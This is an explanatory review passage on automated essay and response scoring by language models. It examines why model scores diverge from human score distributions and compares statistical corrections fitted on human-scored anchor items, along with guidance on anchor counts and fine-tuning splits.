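Sanghi (2026), in *Prompt Design for LLM Essay Scoring*, published in a journal for high-school students, offers weaker evidence. Two models labelled 5,099 parts of student essays as ineffective, adequate or effective, and people had labelled 79% of them adequate. Adding the rubric lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 38% to 30%. Telling the models that most parts are adequate, and to prefer that label when in doubt, raised accuracy for both. But it stayed below the 79% that a rater would get by calling everything adequate.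 (Two trained people agreed on only 72% of the parts, so 79% is a demanding standard.)

Sanghi added this prompt after seeing the models' errors, and it also included advice for the types of passage with the most errors. The gain may therefore not come from the stated shares. An instruction to prefer the middle label suits this dataset unusually well because the human labels cluster there. On an exam where human raters use the whole scale, it would probably make compression worse.

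Stating the expected shares in a prompt requires knowing them, usually from essays that people have already scored. Choosing among 27 prompts also requires scored essays. The same essays could be used to correct the model's scores directly. In the RULERS control, a fit to 200 human scores raised the QWK of direct prompting on all four datasets without changing the prompt.

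## Why a prompt does not carry the human scale

Rewording the prompt closed part of the gap between model and human scores, and scored examples closed more of it than any description did. The remaining gap could have several causes. A rubric may leave the boundaries between scores unclear, and a model may favour certain numbers regardless of the item. The method of reading out a score can change the distribution, and training on human preferences may discourage extreme scores. Several of these can operate at once, so testing each one requires holding the others constant.

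### Where a 3 becomes a 4

A rubric puts the scores in order, but its wording rarely fixes the boundaries between them. Suppose a 3 requires "adequate" development and a 4 requires "good" development. Two raters could both follow this rubric and rank 100 essays identically, yet one might give at least a 4 to the best 30 essays and the other, more severe rater only to the best five. Similarly, a rater who sets the top boundary too high and the bottom one too low compresses the scores toward the middle.

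Human raters learn the boundaries partly from training, as the Massachusetts scorers do. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) reports the same for BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. BESTEP raters attend workshops with real responses before they apply the published rubrics. A model that receives only the rubric does not get this training.

If open boundaries are the main problem, model scores should match human scores more closely in how they rank essays than in how high they are, and scored examples should help more than longer descriptions. The evidence so far fits both predictions. The twelve models in Sunkavalli's audit had similar correlations with human scores, but their average scores were up to 219 points apart. Full rubrics helped on some datasets and hurt on others, while examples usually helped. But open boundaries don't explain everything, because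 GPT-5 was shown five clock drawings for each score and still gave a lower score to almost half of the drawings that people had scored 5.

A model that scores one item per call also sees no other items, whereas a teacher who has read 50 essays knows what a typical one looks like. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* attributes the high ratings that twelve models gave chatbot responses to this lack of comparison, because most responses look strong in isolation. The ratings were so bunched together that Llama 70B gave the response GPT-4 preferred a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%.

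That account explains why scores bunch together, but not whether they bunch too high or too low. Models scored English school essays too low, and they saw those essays in isolation too. Showing the model more items is not enough either. When Kay and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 Instant the same essays one after another in a single chat, its marks went from too severe to too lenient. Unscored essays can show a model what typical work looks like, but not which score people give it.

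### Numbers that models favour

A score is also a number token, and a model may favour some number tokens regardless of the item it is rating. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses, while Mistral-Small gave more 4s than people did. *PRAIB* (2026) compared models' ratings of research papers with those of human reviewers. DeepSeek's ratings clustered at 2 and 8, and Qwen's share of 8s was 33 percentage points above the human share. A general tendency to score towards the middle would not produce either pattern. But a lenient rater also gives many high scores, so a cluster alone can't show that the model favours the number token itself.

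Instruction-tuned models favor certain numbers even when they have no item to rate. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random integer and calculated the probability of every possible answer from the token probabilities, so there was no sampling error. For numbers from 1 to 5, the most likely answer was 3 in 30 of 33 combinations of instruction-tuned model and prompt format. For 1 to 10, it was 7 in 28 of 33. The tuned models almost never returned the lowest or highest number.

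Choosing a random number is a different task from scoring, although this pattern looks a lot like compression. People asked for a random number also tend to avoid the ends, and the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka suggested that they do so to make the answer look spontaneous. A model could have learned that habit without it affecting its scores. The two tasks may even have opposite biases. Ansari's tuned models almost never chose multiples of 10 between 1 and 100. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that GPT-4o favoured round numbers when it rated responses from 1 to 99. A typical multiple of 5 had a probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for a number next to one. The models differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason to doubt that each number token has one fixed bias.

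Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, nevertheless used random numbers to correct scores. They gave a model ten differently worded requests for a random number within the scoring range and averaged the probabilities of each number. In the better version of the method, the scoring instructions came before each request. The corrected probability of a score y is then proportional to

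p(y) / R(y)^λ

where p(y) is the model's probability of that score for the item, R(y) is its average probability in the random-number test, and λ sets the strength of the correction.

For example, an item might have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on scores 3, 4 and 5, while the model gives these numbers probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 when it picks at random. With λ at 1, dividing the first set by the second gives 1, 1.25 and 1.5, which rescale to 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40. The most likely score changes from 4 to 5, but the mean rises only from 4.10 to 4.13.

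Asato and colleagues tested five open models on four tasks and used the probability-weighted mean as the score. They compared their method with contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from an empty input such as "N/A". The figures are averages over the five models.

| Task | Rank correlation, uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Random-number correction | Mean squared error, uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Random-number correction |
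|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.75 | 1.87 | 1.69 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 2.15 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 3.01 | 1.49 | 1.57 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 2.86 | 0.97 | 1.21 |

On three tasks, the random-number correction roughly halved the squared error, so part of these models' error probably came from a bias unrelated to the item. Ranking gains were less general. On sentence similarity, most of the improvement came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the other four models gained about 0.02 on average. Overall, contextual calibration did about as well as the random-number correction.

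The correction failed on helpfulness. Most of the models gave a 3 to most answers, although 4 was the most common human score. When the same models picked random numbers, they showed little bias towards 3, so the correction raised the probability of a 3 even further. The random-number test did not detect whatever made the models overuse that score.

The test may also need improvement. Asato and colleagues found that Llama favoured the highest numbers and Gemma favoured both the lowest and the highest, which conflicts with Ansari's finding that tuned models almost never return the ends of the range. One possible reason is that a model may be about to start its reply with a word instead of a number. The number tokens then have a tiny total probability, and rescaling them to sum to one gives a distribution that is a poor guide to the model's answers. Ansari excluded cases where valid answers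 had a total probability below 0.10, while Asato and colleagues report no such check.

Telling a model to avoid an overused number may not help much. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a random number from 1 to 100 returned 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model returned 37 in 52% of calls. Similarly, telling a model to give fewer 8s could make it give too many 7s.

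Changing the score range in the prompt also changes the model's bias. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) found that ratings of summaries depended heavily on the range, and that models from the same family had similar biases. Contrastive decoding uses the difference between two related models' outputs to cancel the bias they share. It raised the average rank correlation with human ratings by up to a relative 11.7%, but it works on token probabilities, so a prompt cannot do the same.

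### Reading out a score

The same token probabilities can produce quite different score distributions, depending on how they are converted to scores. Suppose 100 items all have the probabilities used above, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on scores 3, 4 and 5. Taking the most likely score (the mode) gives every item a 4, and taking the mean gives every item a 4.1. Sampling, which picks each score at random according to its probability, gives about 20 threes, 50 fours and 30 fives.

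Sampling therefore reproduces the spread in the model's probabilities, but here the spread is pure noise, because the model has no reason to give one of these items a 3 and another a 5. Over a set of items that differ,

variance of sampled scores = variance of the items' means + average variance within items

If the items' mean scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and the score probabilities for each item also have a standard deviation of 0.7, the sampled scores have a standard deviation of 0.99. Sampling then matches the spread of human scores if theirs is about the same, but the added noise lowers the correlation with human scores by 29%, for example from 0.70 to 0.49. Averaging many samples of each item removes the noise, but it also returns the scores to the narrower distribution of the means.

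Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the mode on pairs of responses for which people had chosen the better one. Four models scored each response from 1 to 9. A pair counted as correct if the better response got the higher score, and as half correct if the scores tied. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, some of which used prompts that showed both responses together. When the models scored the responses separately and without written reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on the main benchmark was 84.0% with the mode and 88.0% with the mean, and Llama 3.1 8B's was 72.2% with the mode and 79.3% with the mean.

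Most of the mean's advantage over the mode came from breaking ties. The mode gave both responses the same score in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and on those pairs the mean favoured the better response about 70% of the time. So a model's probabilities contain ranking information that its written score leaves out. The experiment tested only ranking, and a method that ranks better does not necessarily produce a distribution closer to the human one.

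Reasoning before the score removed much of this information. When GPT-4o first wrote a short explanation, the average standard deviation of its score distribution for a single response fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3. Once the model has written an explanation that favors one view, the probability concentrates on one score, so the mean is close to the mode. Llama's accuracy with the mean fell from 79.3% to 72.7%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt for each setting, so models trained to reason at length may behave differently.

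This narrowing happens within each item and differs from compression across items. A model could be certain of every score and still use the whole scale. Narrower probabilities may even widen the distribution of mean scores across items, because a mean taken over uncertain probabilities is rarely near the ends of the scale. The pile-up of 2s that Xiong and colleagues saw after step-by-step reasoning therefore needs another explanation.

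The full set of probabilities also matched the spread of opinion about an item slightly better than a single score did. On 1,000 chatbot responses that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, GPT-4o's probabilities had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.75 points from the human ratings, compared with 0.87 for its most likely score. This comparison covers the distribution of ratings for each item, not the distribution of scores across items. The way a score is read from the probabilities can explain ties and some loss of spread, but it can't explain scores far below the human ones. If a model puts nearly all its probability on 2 and people give a 4, the mode, the mean and the samples will all be too low.

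### Preference training as a possible cause

Developers first train a base model to predict text. They then usually train it on instructions with good answers (instruction tuning) and on people's choices between answers (preference tuning). *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* offers the hypothesis that preference tuning teaches models human annotators' aversion to extreme ratings, but its experiments did not include base models. If the hypothesis is right, base models should use the ends of the scale more than tuned models do, and the shift away from the ends should appear mainly during preference tuning.

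*Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four small base models with their tuned versions. The models rated translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9, and each final score was the average of ten samples. The tuned models' scores bunched around 8, and their distributions had similar shapes even where the human distributions differed. The paper measured bunching by kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when most scores are close together and a few are far away. On English–German translations, tuning raised kurtosis from 0.3 to 128 for Gemma and from 0.4 to 53 for Mistral.

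The paper concludes that tuning causes the bunching, but its results are mixed. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar corrections, but in only 15 of 28 on translations, where it rose in all seven language pairs for Gemma and in one for Qwen. For Nepali and Sinhala, it fell in three of the four models, which the researchers think may reflect how little of the tuning data is in those languages.

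A wide spread of scores from a base model is also weak evidence that it understands the scale. Averages of ten nearly random scores would roughly follow a bell curve, so a base model that ignored the translation would also have a kurtosis near zero. The tuned models correlated better with human scores in 32 of the 40 comparisons, even though their scores bunched together. When scores gather at 8 on a scale from 0 to 9, an aversion to extremes alone might explain the missing 9s but not the missing 4s.

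Tests that ask models for random numbers give cleaner evidence that tuning narrows a model's choices, although they don't involve scoring. Ansari compared 15 base models with their tuned versions, and in all 15 pairs the tuned version spread its answers less evenly. The base models already avoided the ends of the range, returning each at only 0.30 to 0.60 times the rate of a typical number in between, and tuning made those answers almost disappear.

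West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, come closest to separating the effects of the training stages. They asked Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions of it for random numbers from 0 to 10. The base model's choices were the most evenly spread. The version with only instruction tuning came next, followed by the versions with preference tuning. Instruction tuning thus seems to narrow the choices, and preference tuning seems to narrow them further.

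Tuning probably makes a model's number choices more concentrated. It is still unknown whether preference tuning in particular compresses scores, and whether it does so by copying human caution. A direct test would have one model score the same essays after each stage of its training and compare the spread of the scores at equal rank agreement.

### What 25 base models represent

A model might also fail to distinguish the qualities that a rubric describes. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of these qualities inside 25 base models with 0.13 to 10.3 billion parameters, using 75 human-scored BESTEP responses. As each model was about to write a score, they recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They fitted a regression to predict the human score from those activations and tested it on responses left out of the fit.

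| Task | Responses | Average share of human score variance predicted, best layer | Models that beat shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 21 | 43% | 9 of 25 |
| Emails | 24 | 63% | 22 of 25 |
| Essays | 30 | 77% | 25 of 25 |

The percentages are probably too high, since the researchers picked the best of 16 to 42 layers for each model. Even so, they contrast with the models' own scores, which had a median correlation of only 0.41 with the human scores. The models seem to compute more about the quality of a response than their scores reflect. But the regression had an advantage because it learned the human scale from human scores.

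The researchers also tested whether the model represents criteria such as grammar and vocabulary separately. Another model rewrote 26 good responses to make them worse on one criterion at a time, and two trained raters confirmed which criterion had become worse. The average difference in activations between the original and worse versions gave a "direction" for each criterion. In the two longer tasks, these directions were partly separate.

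Adding a direction to the activations while a model scored a response raised the score for five of the six criteria. But if a response had bad grammar, adding the vocabulary direction raised the score almost as much as adding the grammar direction. Over all comparisons, the matching direction raised scores by only 0.007 points more, less than 2% of its effect. If prompted raters work similarly, a more detailed paragraph about grammar might shift every score a little instead of making the grammar score more accurate.

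That inference is tentative. The study used a single prompt and one English test on small base models without instruction tuning, and it did not vary the rubric's wording. The responses also had no separate human scores for each criterion. Human raters too let their overall impression influence such scores, so the shared effect could accurately reflect how people rate.

### What a longer prompt could supply

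Some of these causes leave room for better wording, but most also involve a fact about human scoring that the wording can't supply.

| Cause | What a longer prompt could do | What needs human-scored items |
|---|---|---|
| Open boundaries in the rubric | Replace vague words with conditions that a reader can check | Where people place each boundary in practice |
| No view of other items | Describe typical work or include several items | Which score people give to typical work |
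| Favoured numbers | Change the scale, though the bias may only move | How strongly to correct the bias |
| Readout | Ask for the score without reasoning first | Which readout comes closest to the human scores |
| Preference training, if it matters | Ask for use of the whole scale, with uncertain effect | How often people use the ends, and for which items |

The correction for favoured numbers shows how hard it is to do without human scores. Asato and colleagues measured the bias without them, but used between 208 and 1,500 human-scored items per task to choose λ. When they allowed values of λ up to 10 instead of 1, the average rank correlation on summaries fell from 0.38 to 0.31, because the best λ for those items was not the best for new ones.

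Scored examples in a prompt are also human-scored data, which probably explains why they work better than other changes to the prompt. But they are a small sample, so they locate the boundaries between scores only roughly. An essay scored 3 and another scored 4 show only that the boundary lies somewhere between those two essays, and a five-point scale has four boundaries. Without any human scores, nobody can tell whether a model's average is too high or too low, so asking it to be stricter is as likely to widen the gap between its average and the human average as to narrow it.

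## Correcting a prompted model's scores without training it

A short formula can move a model's scores onto the human scale without changing the prompt or the model's weights. People score an anchor set, and the model scores the same items with the prompt and settings it will use later. Comparing the two sets of scores can show how severe the model is and how much of the scale it uses. An analyst fits the formula to these scores, then applies it to the model's scores for every other item. This is the main alternative to fine-tuning, and it takes very little computing; Subasic and colleagues fitted each of their corrections in under 10 milliseconds on a laptop.

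### Formulas for the common corrections

In the formulas, m is the model's score for an item. H and M are the average human and model scores on the anchor set, and s_H and s_M are the standard deviations of those scores.

A mean offset adds the average difference between human and model scores:

corrected score = m + (H − M)

This removes severity and leaves the spread unchanged. Linear equating also stretches the scores around their mean until their standard deviation matches the human one:

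corrected score = H + (s_H / s_M) × (m − M)

Many analysts fit a least-squares line instead, the line with the smallest squared error on the anchor set. Its formula has one extra factor, the correlation r between the two sets of scores:

corrected score = H + r × (s_H / s_M) × (m − M)

The corrected scores then have only r times the human spread. Papers call both versions "linear", so it's worth checking which one a paper uses.

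Isotonic regression predicts the average human score at each model score instead of fitting a straight line, but it never lets the prediction fall as the model's score rises. Suppose 20 anchors with a model score of 3 have an average human score of 3.4, while five anchors with a model score of 4 average only 3.1. The method pools the two groups and predicts their combined average, 3.34, for both.

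Quantile mapping, which testing specialists call equipercentile equating, ignores which human score belongs to which item. It finds the rank of an item's score among the model's scores and returns the human score at the same rank:

corrected score = F_H⁻¹(F_M(m))

F_M(m) is the share of anchors that the model scored m or lower. F_H is the same share for human scores, and F_H⁻¹ turns a share back into a human score. If the model scored 80% of the anchors 7 or lower, a 7 is corrected to the 80th percentile of the human scores.

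Tied scores can distort the correction on short scales. In the example with 100 items, the model gave 95 items a 3 or less, and the human score at rank 95 is 5. Applied literally, the formula would turn every 3 into a 5 and give half of the items the top score. Using the middle of the tied ranks avoids this. The model's 3s occupy ranks 51 to 95, and the human score at the middle rank, 73, is 4, so each 3 becomes a 4.

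### The 100 items after correction

The next table shows the results of applying each correction to the same 100 items, with fractional scores allowed. Every method looks slightly better here than it would on new items, because the same items were used for fitting and testing.

| Correction | 1 becomes | 2 becomes | 3 becomes | 4 becomes | Mean squared error | Standard deviation | QWK | Wasserstein distance |
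|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Mean offset | 1.50 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Linear equating | 0.55 | 2.18 | 3.82 | 5.45 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Least-squares line | 1.37 | 2.46 | 3.54 | 4.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.20 | 2.49 | 3.53 | 4.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Quantile mapping | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

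Linear equating reaches a QWK of 0.67, the highest any linear correction can reach, and a curved correction could add only about 0.001 here. The least-squares line and isotonic regression have the smallest squared errors, but their scores still vary less than the human scores, with a standard deviation of 0.73 compared with 1.10.

Even after quantile mapping, the Wasserstein distance is 0.50. The model gave 45 items a 2, and each correction has to give all 45 the same new score, but the human scores at those ranks include 1s, 2s and 3s. A correction that preserves the model's order can bring the distance below 0.50 only by splitting the ties at random.

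Rounding matters more than the choice of formula here. Once scores are rounded to whole numbers from 1 to 5, linear equating, the least-squares line, isotonic regression and quantile mapping all convert the model's four distinct scores to 1, 2, 4 and 5. No item gets a 3, although people gave 3s to 40 items, and exact agreement falls from 41% to 36%. The offset doesn't help either, because rounding half a point up makes the model half a point too lenient, and rounding it down restores the original scores. Using an average score weighted by token probabilities would help, since it gives the correction many distinct values instead of four.

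### Why the ranking stays the same

All these corrections are monotone, meaning a higher model score never gets a lower corrected score, so they can't reorder items. (The exception would be a line that slopes downwards, which happens only if the model's scores run opposite to the human ones.) They can't separate ties either. In the example, the model gave a 3 to seven items that people scored 5 and to four that people scored 2. Any of the corrections gives all 11 the same score, because it uses only the model's 3. Subasic and colleagues found the same median rank correlation with human scores, 0.494, before and after correction.

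### Quantile matching on five-point ratings

Subasic and colleagues made the broadest comparison of corrections, testing 17 methods on ratings by GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller open models. The models rated chatbot answers, summaries and conversations from five datasets, all on five-point scales. The researchers kept 30% of each dataset for testing. Their preferred method, streaming quantile matching, is quantile mapping that updates its counts of human and model scores after each new anchor.

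The table gives medians over the datasets, models and rating criteria. The uncorrected figures follow from the percentage improvements in the paper.

| Correction | Average error | Wasserstein distance | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Quantile matching with token probabilities | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Average of the nearest anchors | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
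| Least-squares line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

The methods have similar average error and exact agreement but vary widely in how well they match the human distribution. Isotonic regression cut the average error by about a quarter but made the Wasserstein distance worse. Like any method that minimizes squared error, it compresses the scores.

The plots in Subasic and colleagues' paper may slightly overstate quantile matching's lead over methods fitted only once. They show each method at the checkpoint that did best on the test items, and a method that updates after every anchor has more checkpoints to choose from. However, the paper reports that quantile matching still leads when all methods have seen the same data.

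Averaged over all the methods, correction also closed 84% of the gap in average error between GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-OSS-20B, leaving them within 0.023 points of each other. The gap grew for Qwen3.5-2B, another cheaper model, though the researchers failed to process up to 20% of its outputs.

No method brought the error on BiGGen Bench within 5% of the benchmark error, which appears to be an average over all five datasets. Each BiGGen Bench item has its own rubric, so a 3 from the model may be too harsh under one rubric and too generous under another, and a single formula has to average over both. But a dataset with unusually large errors could miss the benchmark even if correction helped. The result is a good reason to fit a separate correction for each rubric, and weaker evidence that correction is useless when rubrics vary.

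### Quantile mapping on Portuguese essays

In Sunkavalli's audit, quantile mapping did worst of the three corrections. Sunkavalli fitted each correction on 100 of the Portuguese essays and tested it on 400 others, using 200 random splits. The errors below are root mean squared errors in points out of 1,000, averaged over the models. The last two columns are for Nova Lite, a cheap model that scores severely, with a pass mark of 600.

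| Correction | Error | Essays that Nova Lite wrongly fails | Essays that Nova Lite wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Quantile mapping | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The offset accounted for most of the improvement, but Nova Lite still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Some of these disagreements are probably due to mistakes in the human scores. Sunkavalli nevertheless concludes that none of the models is fit to make pass or fail decisions alone, which seems right given these figures. Giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180, the standard deviation of the human scores. The uncorrected models had larger errors than this, and quantile mapping brought the error only slightly below it.

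Sunkavalli blames overfitting for quantile mapping's result, but the audit's own numbers point to another cause. With unlimited anchors, the two kinds of correction would have these errors, apart from small effects of the distributions' shapes:

- least-squares line: s_H × √(1 − r²)
- any correction that matches the human spread: s_H × √(2(1 − r))

The models' average correlation with the human scores was 0.515. With a standard deviation of 180, the formulas give errors of 154 and 177, almost exactly those in the table. So the audit's "linear equating" was apparently a least-squares line, and quantile mapping would have had much the same error however many anchors Sunkavalli used.

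Quantile mapping also worked as intended. It wrongly failed as many essays as it wrongly passed, so Nova Lite's pass rate matched the human one. After the offset, Nova Lite's pass rate was 6 percentage points too high.

### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the studies' different metrics. Subasic and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance, which favours matching the spread, and average absolute error, which gives large misses less weight than squared error does. Sunkavalli measured squared error, which matching the spread always increases. Dividing the two formulas above shows that the error is √(2 / (1 + r)) times that of the least-squares line, which is 15% larger at a correlation of 0.5 and 3% larger at 0.9.

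Scale length and anchor count may add to the difference. Quantile mapping on a five-point scale needs only four boundaries, and Subasic and colleagues had roughly 1,000 anchors for each criterion in their dataset of summaries. ENEM totals can take 26 values, so with 100 anchors, the highest and lowest values may have one anchor each or none.

The same conflict appears in the conversation-scoring study by Züfle and colleagues, from September 2026. Pairs of strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered a survey, and the researchers combined the answers into a success score. The researchers compared several ways of fitting a line from the models' scores to the human ones. These are average Wasserstein distances on conversations outside the anchor set, with randomly chosen anchors.

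| Fitting method | 8 anchors | 32 anchors | 128 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Least-squares line | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Matching the mean and standard deviation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Line with the smallest Wasserstein distance | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The least-squares line was no better than leaving the scores uncorrected. With correlations of about 0.3 or less, it shrinks the spread of the scores to less than a third of the human spread. Matching the lowest and highest scores was even worse, because it depends on two extreme anchors.

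Züfle and colleagues then applied the same corrections to 200 calls in which someone booked or changed a flight, speaking to an AI agent or a person. For overall success, the average distance between the models' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29. This puts the models on a shared scale, but it may not be the human scale, because people had only compared these calls in pairs. The corrections also did not make the models better judges. The best model picked the call that people preferred for task success 65% of the time, no better than always picking the shorter call, while people agreed with one another 84% of the time.

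Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found similar limits on workplace tasks. They compared scores from 33 combinations of model and scoring method with ratings by workers experienced in the relevant occupations. Workers gave 61% of the answers at least a 7 on a nine-point scale, where 7 meant usable without edits. GPT-OSS-120B gave 78% of the answers at least a 7 because many of its scores lay close to that threshold. A mean offset can't fix this error, since the model's average was only 0.12 points above the workers'.

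Correction removed most of the bias in the averages, but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. When a least-squares correction explains 8.5% of the variance, the standard deviation of its scores is only 29% of that of the human ratings, so very high or very low scores would be rare. Each answer had a single rating, and much of the unexplained variance may come from disagreement among workers.

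### Corrections that can change the order

A correction can reorder items only if it uses something besides the model's score. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, do this with Bridge, a statistical model of how human and model scores relate. They first get the model's probability for every score, from its tokens or from 50 sampled answers, and condense these into one number, z_M, on a continuous line. They then fit the position of the human score boundaries on that line:

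P(human score is k or lower) = σ(a_k − z_H), with z_H = (z_M − c × x) / b

Here a_k is the boundary just above score k, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The feature x could be the answer's length, and c is how much x shifts the model's score when human opinion stays the same. The factor b corrects the spread. If the boundary between 4 and 5 is at 2 and an item has a z_H of 0.5, the probability that a human gives it a 5 is 1 − σ(1.5), or 18%.

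Without features, Bridge keeps the order of z_M, although it can separate items whose written scores tie. Adding features lets it change that order. For example, all six models tested scored longer answers lower than people did, after controlling for the other features, so Bridge raises the scores of long answers relative to short ones.

Maia Polo and colleagues fitted Bridge on 20 to 320 human labels from BiGGen Bench and Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' choices between chatbot answers. Without features, Bridge predicted human ratings better than the models' raw probabilities did on both datasets, and adding features gave a smaller further gain. The BiGGen Bench result is compatible with Subasic and colleagues' findings, because Maia Polo and colleagues compared Bridge with the uncorrected model rather than with the error on easier datasets. They also measured how well Bridge predicts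 each item's rating, not whether the corrected scores follow the human distribution.

A correction can also use the model's written explanation, which can improve the ranking but doesn't always. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) turned each explanation into a list of numbers and fitted a regression on those numbers plus the original score. With 859 human-scored summaries, this cut the mean squared error of Prometheus, an open model built for evaluation, from 6.35 to 2.63 on a seven-point scale. Its rank correlation with human scores fell slightly on the summaries, from 0.32 to 0.29, but rose from 0.15 to 0.24 on ratings of helpfulness, with 2,030 examples.

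### Correcting a pass rate

Sometimes only an overall rate matters, such as the share of students who pass. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction for this case, which uses human labels to estimate how often the model accepts good items and rejects bad ones. With a pass mark of 3 in the worked example, the model passes 46 of the 70 items that people pass (66%) and fails 26 of the 30 that people fail (87%). If the model passes 40% of a new batch, the estimated human pass rate is

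(0.40 + 0.87 − 1) / (0.66 + 0.87 − 1) = 0.51

This correction assumes that both error rates stay the same in the new batch. It corrects the total without showing which students the model failed by mistake.

### How many anchors to collect

Sunkavalli's error with a mean offset was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. It looks as if 10 anchors are nearly enough, and for the error on a single essay they are. If s is the standard deviation of the differences between human and model scores, an offset fitted on n anchors has an expected squared error of

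s² × (1 + 1/n)

When s is 159 points, this formula gives Sunkavalli's three errors exactly. Nearly all of the error comes from disagreement about individual essays, which more anchors can't reduce.

Averages need many more anchors, because the error in the offset is the same for every essay. That error has a standard deviation of s/√n, which is 50 points with 10 anchors, 29 with 30 and 16 with 100. A school that used 10 anchors could easily report an average 50 points too high or too low.

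Stretching the scores also requires more anchors. If the correlation is 0.67 and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the 95% margin of error on the stretching factor is about 27% with 30 anchors and 15% with 100.

Züfle and colleagues recommend using 32 anchors to match the mean and standard deviation. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no reliable gain from a line fitted on fewer than about 40 anchors, and the same items helped more as scored examples in the prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues found that correction helped more and that up to 80 examples in the prompt brought only slight gains, but they tested this on one model and one split of the data. It makes sense to try both uses, as long as the correction and the prompt use different anchors.

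Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, estimates that a linear correction stops improving after 30 to 50 anchors. A flexible curve matched the distribution less well than the line with 100 anchors, but did better on every measure with 1,500. Morandi used simulated model scores with a built-in bend that no line could fit, and GPT-4 scores in place of human ones, so it is uncertain how many anchors the curve would need to outperform the line on real data. For the updating methods that Subasic and colleagues tested, the error was typically about 9% above the lowest in the same run after 100 anchors, and 5% to 6% above it after 200.

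On this evidence, 30 anchors are enough to remove a large offset from individual scores. About 100 is a sensible minimum for stretching the scores or reporting averages, and quantile mapping probably needs 200 or more, especially on a long scale. These numbers cover only fitting the correction. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) separately counts the labels used to choose among fitted corrections, because the one that performs best on a small set may do so by chance. A final check needs more items, not used for fitting or choosing.

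The anchors should be a random sample of the items that the model will score. Collecting equal numbers at each human score distorts the distribution that the correction aims for, even though it seems to represent the ends of the scale more fairly. With 20 anchors at each of five scores, quantile mapping would give the top score to about 20% of items, even if people give it to 10%.

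## Choosing the training target and the loss when fine-tuning a rater

Most correction formulas leave a model's ranking of items unchanged. Fine-tuning can improve the ranking because it changes how the model computes a score from the text. But it doesn't automatically reproduce the human score distribution. Two raters trained on the same essays can produce quite different distributions if one learns to match the exact human score and the other to minimize its average error.

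### From scored items to new weights

Fine-tuning a rater requires items that people have scored, and a few thousand can be enough. In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama base model on 4,000 chatbot responses that annotators had rated from 0 to 10. The developer must also choose the training target, the human score that the model should predict. If that score is an average over several raters, the model will learn the distribution of the averages, which is narrower than that of individual scores.

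The next step is to divide the items into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final check. In *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 product reviews for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. A random split works if the rater will only score new answers to known questions. If it will score answers to new questions, all the answers to one question have to go in the same set. Otherwise the model can learn, for example, that answers to question 7 usually get a 2, which improves its test results but doesn't help it score answers to new questions.

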